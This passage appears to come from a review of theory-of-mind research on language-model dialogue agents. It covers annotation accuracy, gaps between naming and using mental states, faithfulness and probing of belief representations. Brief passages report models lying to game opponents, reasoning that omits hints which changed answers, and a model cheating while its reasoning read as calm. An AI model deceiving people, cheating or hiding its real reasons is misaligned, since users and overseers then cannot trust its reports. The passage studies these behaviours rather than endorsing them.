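Three models read the transcripts and recorded, after each of 1,142 utterances, any change in what the searcher and the director believed, intended to do or thought the other believed. Two human annotators did the same and settled their disagreements. Another two annotators also watched video from the searcher's head camera and of the director's map, and their record served as the standard.

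A language model then compared the other records with this one. The table adds up the differences it found over all six conversations. It combines two overlapping categories for beliefs that conflicted with the standard:

| Record | Conflicting | Missing | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 199 | 394 | 645 | 1,238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 956 | 930 | 1,510 | 3,396 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 818 | 1 | 446 | 1,265 |
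| People without video | 961 | 383 | 233 | 1,577 |

"Unsupported" means that a record contained something the standard neither confirmed nor contradicted. People had the fewest of these, but they had more conflicting beliefs than any of the models. Some errors were hard to avoid without the video, because a transcript may not show which room the searcher is in.

These totals are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because each model judged its own record. Claude's high total could mean that it tracked the team badly, judged strictly, or wrote more. Claude also judged the human record.

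Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' decisions on one conversation. Of the differences flagged by o3-mini, 87.6 per cent were real, compared with 79.1 per cent for Gemma and 72.5 per cent for Claude judging its own record. When Claude judged the human record, only 52.4 per cent were real. There were 98 confirmed differences for people, 147 for Gemma, 155 for o3-mini and 383 for Claude. People did best on this conversation, though the check couldn't reveal errors that a judge had missed.

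An unsupported statement may still be true. When the director asked whether there was a door straight ahead, o3-mini wrote that the director's goal was to confirm features of the environment to navigate accurately. The judge marked this as unsupported because the standard recorded no new goal at that point, but it is a sensible reading of the question.

Still, the models added far more of these statements than people did, even though their prompt allowed them to write "no change". ToMAgent has to write a full paragraph before every line, whether or not anything has changed, so it may well add even more.

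## Whether the written mental states guide behaviour

An agent can describe its partner correctly and then not act on that description. Before her last line in the conversation about the play, Sophia writes that she aims to secure a fair price for the rights, but the line doesn't mention a price. Keith could likewise write that Sharon doesn't know about the second blanket in the car and then never tell her about it.

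### Naming a state, predicting and acting

Explicit theory of mind is correctly saying what someone believes, wants or feels. Applied theory of mind is using knowledge of that mental state to predict behaviour or choose an action. For example, Keith shows explicit theory of mind if he writes "Sharon doesn't know there's another blanket", and applied theory of mind if he predicts that she won't look for it or if he tells her about it.

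Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide theory of mind differently, into "literal" and "functional". Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict other people's behaviour, including the beliefs and feelings behind it. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour in response. So they would count the prediction that Sharon won't look in the car as literal, although most people who use the word "applied" would call it applied.

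They illustrate the difference with rock, paper, scissors. A language model plays 100 rounds against an opponent that makes the same move every time. It should soon win nearly every round. Riemer and colleagues measure how far it falls short by its regret, the average number of points it loses per round compared with the best possible play:

regret per round = (1/*T*) × Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ), summed over the *T* rounds

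Here *r*ₜ is the model's score in round *t* and *r*\*ₜ is the best player's. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chooses at random has a regret of about 1.

Meta's Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8 per cent of the time, but its regret was 0.97. Playing the best reply to its own predictions would have reduced this to 0.05. Riemer and colleagues used separate prompts for the predictions and the moves, so the model could predict "rock" in response to one and ignore that prediction when responding to the other. ToMAgent's design addresses this problem by including the model's paragraph about mental states in the prompt for its next line. However, these are old models, and the game requires no insight into anyone's mind beyond noticing a repeated move.

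### Reminding a model of its own answer

SimpleToM tests explicit and applied theory of mind on the same stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy. The model answers three questions, each with two options: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

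Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave 1,147 such stories to three models. They also tried a reminder, which the creators of SimpleToM had devised. The model first answers the question about awareness, and the software then pastes that question and the model's own answer into the prompt for the next question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

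| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Behaviour, with reminder | Judgement | Judgement, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 28.9 | 63.2 | 26.2 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.4 | 50.7 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0 | 69.6 | 74.8 | 3.1 | 17.6 |

Llama scored 28.9 per cent, well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so it wasn't choosing at random. It usually chose the action that would make sense if Mary knew about the mould, even though it had just answered, in a separate prompt, that she didn't.

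The reminder more than doubled Llama's score, although it contained nothing the model couldn't already work out. This is the best evidence so far that writing down a mental state can help a model that could already name it. SimpleToM reports that the same reminder also helped a larger model, raising GPT-4o's score on behaviour from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent.

Two features of the experiment limit what this result shows. The researchers chose the question, so the reminder concerned the one fact that mattered, whereas an agent like ToMAgent has to decide which of many possible beliefs to write about. Every story is also about someone who is unaware of something, so a model could get every awareness question right by always answering "no", and anything that nudged it towards the uninformed action would raise its behaviour score. Adding stories in which Mary has seen the mould would show whether the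 reminder makes the model's prediction depend on what she knows.

The reminder also helped much less with judgements. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, always answered that the character was unaware, but then nearly always judged the uninformed action unreasonable. Even with the reminder, its judgements were right only 17.6 per cent of the time. An agent with this weakness could write that Sharon doesn't know about the blanket in the car and still blame her for not fetching it.

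Saxena and colleagues also briefly retrained each model on a related question and its answer before testing it. Llama scored 69.7 per cent on behaviour with both this retraining and the reminder, so the reminder accounted for most of the improvement.

Correct mental-state text barely helped on DynToM, a harder test with questions about how characters' mental states change and affect one another over five scenes. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in each scene. Qwen's overall score rose from 35.7 to 42.2 per cent, Llama's from 19.7 to 22.0 and GPT-oss's from 13.0 to 14.5, where guessing would give about 14. Even with this table, the models couldn't reason reliably about how the states were connected.

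The size of the gap also depends on the test. Saxena and colleagues define the gap as accuracy on explicit questions minus accuracy on applied ones. On SimpleToM, Llama's gap was 71.9 points, with behaviour and judgement questions combined. On DynToM, Qwen scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. The two kinds of question can differ in difficulty for other reasons, so a gap on one test doesn't measure how well a model applies theory of mind in general.

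### Predicting a conversation from mental states alone

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to real conversations between people involving counselling, emotional support and attempts at persuasion. In the explicit task, a model reads part of a conversation and chooses the best description of a speaker's mental state. The descriptions cover the usual five dimensions plus trust.

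In the applied task, the model gets only those descriptions and has to choose which of four continuations fits them. Yadav and colleagues leave out the conversation because a model could otherwise pick the continuation that stays on topic.

Most of the 14 models did well on the explicit task, identifying mental states, but very badly on the applied one, choosing the right continuation. Depending on the type of conversation, DeepSeek-V3 scored 97 to 99 per cent on the explicit task and 10 to 12 per cent on the applied one. GPT-5 scored 93 to 95 per cent on the first and 15 to 17 per cent on the second. The exception was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which chose the right continuation 80 to 87 per cent of the time.

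Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so most models did worse than chance. They must have picked particular wrong answers, which GPT-4o had written to resemble the right one. When the researchers replaced these wrong answers with unrelated continuations, GPT-5's score on the counselling conversations rose from 14.7 to 94.9 per cent. So GPT-5 could match mental states to a conversation when the differences between the answers were obvious, but usually failed when they were subtle.

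Even experts found some of these questions hard. A professional counsellor answered all 20 of a sample correctly, but one of the researchers, an expert in analysing dialogue, scored 80 per cent, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The people who checked the questions disagreed so often that only 54.3 per cent of the questions were kept. Yadav and colleagues call the difference between people and models stark, which is fair for most of the models but not for the best one.

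An agent in a conversation has an easier task because it can read what both sides have said. Models' scores on the applied task improved steadily as Yadav and colleagues restored more of the conversation. Access to the conversation helps the agent but makes its mental-state text harder to evaluate, because when ToMAgent replies sensibly, it may have relied on the conversation and hardly used that text.

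### Acting on what a partner knows

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on what others know, rather than having them choose a continuation from several options. Several agents work as a team on tasks in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only certain rooms, has some information that the others lack and can send only a few messages. The team succeeds if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what the others know.

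Juneja and colleagues tested seven models three times on each of 150 hard tasks, and no model completed any task on all three attempts. The most successful model, DeepSeek-v3.2, succeeded in 8.3 per cent of attempts. Gemini-Pro answered 63.3 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly but succeeded in only 6.7 per cent of attempts. On the 150 standard tasks, the best model, Gemini-Flash, succeeded in 42.5 per cent of attempts and completed 22.5 per cent of tasks on all three attempts.

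Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 of them to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet an object should go on but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. The researchers had also checked that the agents could complete each task when every agent had all the information, so the household environment did not explain the failures.

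However, on the standard tasks four of the seven models had a higher success rate than their score on the belief questions. Gemini-Flash, for example, answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, well below its success rate. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4-mini scored higher on the belief questions than on the tasks, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both. The hard tasks were written by a model that had been shown more examples of tasks that leading models failed to complete. This method favours tasks that are hard to complete, whether or not their belief questions are difficult, and all seven models answered the belief questions better on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. The results on the hard tasks therefore probably exaggerate how much better models are at describing beliefs than at acting on them. The low success rates are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use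 such agents.

The timing of the questions also matters, because an agent that answers correctly at the end may not have worked out what its partner knew until it was too late to help.

Liang and Nakamura (2026), in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, found almost the opposite pattern. They asked models to choose what a character should say to support someone in a group, and also to say how a remark would change people's mental states and why. GPT-4o chose the right remark 62 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of mental state involved, but scored only 33 to 41 per cent on the questions about effects, reasons and longer plans. A model can evidently choose a sensible remark without being able to predict or explain its effects. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't improve its overall score, which went from 48.9 to 47.5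 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for people.

In *Analysis of the Correlation Between Theory of Mind and Dialogue Ability*, Iseno, Ohashi and colleagues tested whether models that do better on theory of mind tests are also better at dialogue, using seven models and six dialogue tasks. Scores on FANToM, the test in which characters miss parts of a group conversation, had a correlation of 0.85 with average scores on the dialogue tasks. But the correlation was 0.89 with Wordle, a word-guessing game played against a simple program, and only 0.54 with a mutual-friend game. Since Wordle hardly involves anyone's mental states, the most likely explanation is that generally capable models did well on everything.

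### Ask, tell or pass

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) designed a game in which the right move depends on what each player knows. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads an account of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. Players outside the room can't see what happens inside. At the end, one player has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point.

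Before that, the model can ask someone what is in a container, tell someone what is in it, or pass. Asking and telling cost half a point, and passing is free. The model therefore shouldn't ask if it already knows the answer, or tell B something that B already believes. The game tests four abilities:

| What the model has to recognise | When it should ask or tell | When it should pass |
|---|---|---|
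| Whether it knows the answer itself | It has left the room and B is still there | It saw the last change |
| Whether B knows | The contents changed while B was out | B has been there throughout |
| Whether B's belief is true | B has a false belief | B has left, but what B believes is still right |
| Who is on its side | Its own team needs the information | Only an opponent would benefit |

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, along with ten people. Some models had to give only their move, others could write out their reasoning first, and several played both ways. The people did well on all four abilities. A player who always makes the same choice scores 50 per cent.

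Without written reasoning, some recent models could keep track of other players. GPT-5.2-chat chose correctly 98.3 per cent of the time both when it had to recognise whether B knew the answer and when it had to recognise whether B's belief was true. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 98.3 per cent on the first but only 60.0 per cent on the second. Like most other models, it erred mainly by telling B things that B already believed. In the detailed results, GPT-4o scored 90.0 per cent on whether B knew the answer, so Ackerman's statement that models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance without reasoning is too broad.

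Without writing out its reasoning first, no model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. In one scenario, C puts an apple in a box and the model's character leaves while everyone else stays. The others could have moved the apple, so the model should ask B. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 passed instead of asking. With it, GPT-5 wrote that the others "could've moved items" and asked B. When they reasoned in writing, several recent models did as well as people on this part of the game, and the best models were nearly perfect on all four parts.

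Reasoning didn't always help. DeepSeek-R1 handled two almost identical scenarios differently. In one, it wrote that the others might have moved the object after it left, and it asked B. In the other, it considered the same possibility but decided that nothing had changed because the story didn't mention a change, and it passed.

#### What the extra tests add

Ackerman also tested whether the models that could track others were tracking their beliefs. Adding irrelevant events to the stories had little consistent effect on models that gave only a move, but adding changes in what players knew or believed made them less accurate. For example, someone might move an object while B was out, making B's belief false, and then move it back, making it true again. If the models had only matched the stories to familiar patterns, extra events of any kind should have made them less accurate. The results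 suggest that the models were updating something like a record of each player's beliefs, but don't show what form the record takes.

In two further experiments, Ackerman separated knowing the states from using them. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The other kept the story but asked about the states directly. The table gives average scores for capable models that gave no written reasoning, seven in the first two columns and six in the last:

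| | Choosing a move from the story | Choosing a move from the list | Answering a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| B's knowledge | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| B's belief | 64.3 | 97.4 | 99.7 |

The models could nearly always say what B wrongly believed, but they often made the wrong move when they had to use that belief. The list almost completely closed this gap between explicit and applied theory of mind.

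The models did poorly at recognising their own ignorance even when asked about it directly, so this failure differs from not using an answer they could readily state. Here the model needs to work out in writing what it does and doesn't know, because reminding it of its first answer would often repeat the mistake.

Ackerman's results offer some support for the "knowledge gaps" heading in ToMAgent's prompt, because they suggest that models most need to write down what the speaker does not know.

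However, the list did more than restate the story. When the model's character had left the room, the list included the line "things can happen while you are out of the room", which is a strong hint to ask. The list was also always correct, whereas an agent has to write its own and may make mistakes.

For the seven weakest models that Ackerman could still test, the list raised the average score only from 39.3 to 48.9 per cent on their own knowledge and from 44.0 to 51.7 per cent on B's knowledge. The same models were right 86.4 per cent of the time when asked directly whether B knew the answer. They could usually identify the mental state, and the prompt stated it, but they still often chose the wrong move. Some of them, such as DeepSeek V3, are far larger than the models used in ToMAgent, so we shouldn't assume that a small model will make good use of accurate mental-state text.

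Models also deceived their opponents much more effectively when they could reason in writing first. If C correctly believes that the apple is in the bag, for example, the model can spend half a point to tell C that the bag contains something else. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, however, lied less than their predecessors.

### Whether longer reasoning does harm

In *To Think or Not To Think*, Gong and colleagues found that longer reasoning often didn't improve models' answers. They used HiToM, a test with beliefs nested up to four deep, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Cat thinks Dan thinks the pumpkin is. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 per cent at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69.3 per cent at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered among responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

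Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged deliberation is harmful in complex theory of mind tasks, but they limited most models' output to 2,048 tokens. That is about 8,200 characters, at roughly four characters per English token. By the same estimate, the errors cluster at roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. Many of the long responses may therefore have been wrong because the model reached the limit before answering.

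The effects of stopping the reasoning early fit this explanation. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent. Qwen3-32B did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens, just below the general limit. Such a small cut could hardly prevent overthinking, but it would guarantee an answer. This doesn't prove that truncation at the general limit caused the errors, since a model could also reach a correct answer and then abandon it. Counting the responses that contained no answer, or repeating the test with a much higher limit, would settle whether truncation was the cause.

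On ToMATO, whose conversations are much more like an agent's, changing o3's reasoning effort made almost no difference, and ToMAgent's paragraphs are only five or six sentences long. So these results give little reason to think that its paragraphs are too long, but they do give some reason not to assume that longer ones would be better.

### Faithfulness

Even when writing improves a model's answers, the text may not describe how the model actually reached them. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the model's output, and it is different from accuracy. A model playing Keith could write "Sharon is frightened, so I'll offer to take turns" and be right about Sharon's fear, but it might have made the same offer whatever she felt, because such offers are common in stories about sharing.

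In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what affected its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

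In the 2026 work on emotion patterns inside Claude, described earlier, a "desperate" pattern sometimes led the model to cheat while its reasoning read as calm. This also suggests that reasoning text can leave out what drives behaviour. But the text can be informative. Gong and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote about finding a justification for one of the listed options instead of working out the answer. When they removed the options from HiToM, the model's score rose from 54.9 to 69.1 per cent, as one would expect if the text had described a real problem.

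Text can also guide a model even if it does not accurately reflect the process that produced it. Yadav and colleagues took Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about the counselling conversations, masked its references to particular options, and pasted it into the prompts of two weaker models. Mistral 24B's score rose from 5.9 to 60.0 per cent and Mistral Nemo's from 6.6 to 49.0. GPT-5's reasoning raised them only to 7.0 and 12.0. The weaker models clearly used Gemini's reasoning, but even after masking it explained why some of the options were wrong, so it contained much more than a description of someone's mental states.

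If the only aim of ToMAgent is a better conversation, whether the written mental states influence what the agent says matters more than whether they are faithful. Faithfulness matters to a developer who reads them to find out why the agent said something or to check whether it is manipulating people.

### Changing the text to see what happens

A researcher can test directly whether mental-state text guides an agent by changing the text, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the agent's next line of dialogue changes to match. Because the model's lines vary even when the text stays the same, the researcher would need to generate many lines from each version and check whether the two versions differ by more than lines from the original ordinarily differ from each other.

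With a model whose probabilities are available, there is also a more precise measure. If *m* is Keith's own paragraph, *m*′ is the altered one, *H* is the context and *u* is the line he actually spoke, the researcher can calculate:

log P(*u* | *m*, *H*) − log P(*u* | *m*′, *H*)

A value well above zero means the line was more likely with the original paragraph than with the altered one, while a value close to zero means the change made little difference. The calculation doesn't show whether the change was sensible, so someone would still have to read the lines that the altered paragraph produces.

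If Keith makes the same offers with and without his paragraph, the paragraph probably doesn't influence them. Hwang and colleagues ran a version of this test on untrained models, which usually scored higher when they wrote mental-state text. But they compared the scores of whole conversations, and they didn't test the trained ToMAgent with its paragraphs removed. Ackerman compared models with and without written reasoning and found large differences. That reasoning covered the rules and the scoring as well as what each player knew, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mental states.

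One test is to replace the paragraph about the partner's mental states with one about someone else. Suppose Keith, talking to Sharon, receives a paragraph about a friend who is warm, cheerful and bored. If his next line is just as good, the benefit came from having a paragraph, not from its being about Sharon. The swap would also provide much of the comparison missing from Hwang and colleagues' experiments, because the new text would match the original in length and style. The closest published test is the burglar game, in which BEDA did worse on average with random beliefs than with estimated ones. But BEDA's beliefs determine which statement it makes, whereas ToMAgent's model can ignore its paragraph.

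Reversing one belief is the most demanding test, because the character's next line has to change in a particular way. If Keith's paragraph says "Sharon doesn't know about the blanket in the car", he might tell her about it, but if it says she does know, he might ask why she hasn't fetched it. The earlier conversation must be consistent with both versions, because otherwise a good model would be right to ignore the altered sentence.

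Yadav and colleagues came close to this when they replaced each set of mental states with a contradictory one and kept the same four continuations. None of the four fitted, so the right answer was a new option, "None of the above". Gemini 3 Pro chose it 80 to 95 per cent of the time. But Mistral 24B, which had scored below 8 per cent on the original task, chose it 97 to 99 per cent of the time. A model that rejected everything would get full marks, so to rule that out the researchers would need to offer "None of the above" with the original mental states too, and check that models stopped choosing it.

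Ackerman's lists are better evidence that written states can control what a model does. Different lists call for different moves, and the capable models usually chose the right one. But the models had no other information about the players, whereas ToMAgent has the whole conversation as well as its paragraph. None of the studies described here reversed a belief in an agent's own paragraph and checked whether its next line changed.

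Such a test would also have to account for the plans in the paragraph. Sophia writes that she will propose a hybrid model and then proposes something like it. If a researcher reversed what she believes about Miles but left the plan in place, she would probably make the same proposal, and the belief would appear to have no effect even though it might have shaped the plan. The fairest test would reverse the belief, remove everything after it, and let the model write the rest of the paragraph again before Sophia speaks.

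## The argument that this is mentalising

The case for saying that these agents mentalise has three premises:

1. To mentalise is to represent another's mental states and use that representation to predict what they will do or to respond to them.
2. Agents such as ToMAgent form representations of their partner's mental states, and these vary with the evidence.
3. The representations shape what the agents say in ways that fit their content.

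If all three are true, these agents mentalise. The first is about what the word means, and the other two are about how the agents work. None of them requires an agent to feel anything or to be right about its partner. Premack and Woodruff allowed for inaccurate attributions, and Keith would still be mentalising if he wrongly concluded that Sharon was furious.

### Does mentalising require anything more?

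The first premise is functionalism, the view that what kind of mental state something is depends on its causes, its interactions with other states and the behaviour it leads to. What it is made of doesn't matter, just as a mousetrap can be made of wood or plastic. On this view, Keith's belief that Sharon is frightened is whatever state is caused by hearing her voice shake and leads him to reassure her if he cares about her. A program in a state with the same causes and effects would have the same belief.

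Gurney and Marsella offer a theory of this general kind. They specify the inputs and outputs of mentalising and leave open which algorithm or neural process connects them. But their definition is narrower than the first premise. For them, mentalising ends when an observer has inferred someone's belief-like state, and predicting or responding is a later use of that inference. An agent that worked out that Sharon was frightened and then said something tactless would still have mentalised. On this definition, the third premise would be unnecessary. It is safer to keep it, because a sentence about Sharon that affects nothing might not reflect any inference about her state.

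The philosopher Daniel Dennett says that an observer takes the "intentional stance" towards something by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer does this when she assumes that it wants to protect its queen, since she could never predict its moves from its circuits. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Dennett as an interpretationist, someone who holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains sufficiently complex behaviour, and that its internal make-up isn't directly relevant.

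On this account, mentalising means taking the intentional stance towards someone else. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly links Dennett's idea of reciprocating a stance to having beliefs about beliefs. We could apply the test to Keith's agent by comparing two observers, one who attributes to it only beliefs about blankets and the cold, and another who also attributes beliefs about what Sharon knows. If the agent mentions the blanket in the car only when Sharon hasn't heard about it, the second observer will predict its lines better.

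One objection is that people take this stance far too readily. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes it as an instinct to infer mental states in anything that can converse with us, and says it causes misconceptions about language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a study in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that an agent understands us, but a weaker objection to the test itself, because a prediction about what the agent will say next can turn out to be wrong.

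#### Human-like computation

Another objection is that only a process like the human one should count as mentalising, but psychologists still disagree about what the human process is. Besides theory-theory and simulation theory, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a two-systems view, in which people simulate quickly and automatically but use theory for slower, more deliberate reasoning. A strict standard based on any one account might exclude some of what people do. The textbook calls it "anthropocentric bias" to dismiss a capacity because a machine doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way.

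Children learn partly through joint attention, pretend play and conversations about what people want, whereas models learn almost entirely from text and need far more language than children do. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* suggests that we may therefore doubt whether a model's use of language indicates theory of mind, as language development does in children. That seems right, but it only removes one piece of evidence that models have theory of mind. It doesn't show that they lack it, any more than learning chess from books shows that someone can't play.

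The objection has some force because, as with the multiplication table, the computation matters in unfamiliar cases. The first premise partly allows for this. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational version of such a table, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would converse well without representing anyone's mental states, so it wouldn't meet the definition. Good conversation alone therefore can't establish the second premise.

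#### Conscious understanding

John Searle's Chinese room is the classic argument that a program could do everything right without understanding anything. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols and passes out fluent answers. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols isn't sufficient for meaning. The person in the room could write the Chinese for "Sharon is frightened" without knowing that the sentence was about fear.

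A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the person, the rules and the symbols together might understand Chinese. Searle rejected this reply, and philosophers still disagree about it.

It would be hard to make consciousness part of the definition of mentalising. Phillips and colleagues argue that adults automatically track what others know, and some of this tracking may happen without conscious thought. A critic could require only that the mentaliser be conscious in general, but would then need to explain why, since mentalising is for explaining and predicting behaviour. The requirement is most plausible for emotions. Perhaps an agent that has never been afraid cannot fully understand what Sharon's fear is like, but it could still work out that she is afraid and expect her to stay close to the tent.

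The first premise is therefore reasonable if the conclusion uses "mentalising" in the same modest sense. People who use the word for something that requires experience can accept all three premises and still deny that these agents mentalise in that sense.

### Meaning for readers and meaning for the system

If Keith's agent writes "Sharon is frightened", the sentence means something to anyone who reads English. The second premise requires more than this, because the meaning might be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase of Stevan Harnad's that Goldstein and Levinstein quote.

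They separate whether a model's output is meaningful from whether the model has a psychology. For example, someone who doesn't know French can read French sentences aloud phonetically. We might wonder whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but the person clearly has beliefs and desires.

Text can have meaning without its producer having a mind. A printed weather forecast, for example, can be false without the printer having a view about the weather. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument by Grindrod, based on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of language. For Millikan, words that do their job by mapping onto some state of affairs can be true or false. Grindrod holds that language models use such a mapping to produce words. But the paper points out that this wouldn't show that a model uses the mapping intentionally,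 so it can't justify attributing mental properties to the model.

### Five conditions for representation

Goldstein and Levinstein therefore look past the text to a model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal activity. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy all of them. The last column applies each condition to Keith's agent:

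| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state is evidence of something, as smoke is of fire | The activations differ depending on whether Sharon is frightened |
| Causal power | The state affects behaviour | Changing the activations changes what Keith says |
| Ordinary reasoning | The state combines with others as beliefs do | From "frightened" and "alone", the agent expects Sharon to want company |
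| Structure | Relations between states match relations between the things they represent | The state for fear is closer to the one for worry than to the one for boredom |
| Selection | The state exists because of what it does | Training favoured the state because it tracked fear |

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still read the contents of the 64 squares from its activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the activations might have contained only the list of moves, with the probe working out the board, so the researchers edited the activations as if a piece had changed colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it must have been using the board information in its activations.

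One might object that a language model has never seen anyone frightened. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a representation doesn't always need a direct connection to what it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading, because a fall in air pressure causes both. A human typing with Sharon would also have only her words to go on, but would have met frightened people before.

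The selection condition raises a problem specific to ToMAgent. On teleosemantic theories, which supply this condition, a state represents whatever it was selected to track. A toad's visual system, for example, evolved states that respond to small, dark, moving things because those states helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection, since it keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors. But ToMAgent's fine-tuning keeps paragraphs that precede good outcomes, whether or not they are true. If it keeps "Sharon is furious" because that sentence leads to generous offers, one could argue that the sentence's function is to produce generous offers rather than to track her anger.

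This probably doesn't happen much, because ToMAgent's fine-tuning is small compared with its earlier training on human writing, in which "furious" mostly describes furious people. It would be a greater worry if developers trained an agent this way for much longer.

#### Representing and believing

Goldstein and Levinstein accept that representation isn't enough for beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. A map, for example, represents a city but has no beliefs about it. They consider two reasons to doubt that language models have these dispositions.

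The first objection is that a model only produces text. They don't find this very troubling, because much human action is now text too, and a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers after it had played the person receiving them, which suggests that it adjusted its strategy to its experience of the game.

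Goldstein and Levinstein take instability more seriously. A small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a goal. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. They conclude that the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, both on interpretationism and on representationalism, the view that a belief is an internal representation with the right role.

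That verdict affects the second premise only if a system must have beliefs itself to attribute mental states to others. If it must, ToMAgent is an easier case than a general chatbot, because its prompt gives it a goal and it has to remain stable for only one conversation. A developer could reword the camping scenario in twenty ways and check whether Keith still tried to keep the blanket and attributed the same mental states to Sharon.

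### Beliefs inside the model

Most of Goldstein and Levinstein's examples concern board games, colours and places. Other researchers have looked for representations of what people believe.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B short stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A co-worker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. Each story came with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." The researchers trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether the statement was true according to Noor, and whether it was true according to a reader who knew everything. Each probe used a simple formula:

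probability that the statement is true = σ(*x* · *w* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations from one small component of the model, *w* and *b* are numbers the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A formula this simple can't do much computation, so if the probe works, the activations probably already contained the information in an accessible form.

Many components revealed what the all-knowing reader would think. Most were no better than chance at revealing what Noor thought, but a group in the middle layers was right more than 80 per cent of the time. (A model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before.)

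Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these representations affected the model's answers by shifting its activations in directions the probes had found. One direction corresponded to false statements that Noor believes. Shifting activations in this direction raised accuracy on false-belief questions from 33 to 66 per cent, while a random shift had no effect. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95 to 85 per cent, so part of the change was a general bias towards false-belief answers. But if the model had ignored whether Noor saw the swap, the two accuracies would have added up to 100. They added up to 128 before the shift and 151 after it, so the model also became better at telling the two cases apart.

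Later work supports the basic finding but shows its limits. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar representations in a model that processes video. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers who tested several model families found that representations of other people's beliefs improved with model size but changed with variations in the prompt that shouldn't matter, while representations of the all-knowing reader's view were more stable.

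Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on similar stories from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. If the questions had the usual two answer options, guessing would score 50 per cent, slightly better than the steered model. They also found more activity related to perceiving emotions and less related to analysis, and concluded that emotional understanding produces the improvement. But comparing activity before and after steering can't show which of the changes caused the improvement.

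#### How a model finds a character's belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B and two other models get from a story to an answer, which probes don't explain. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes hers contains.

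The process they found works roughly like a cloakroom:

1. The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
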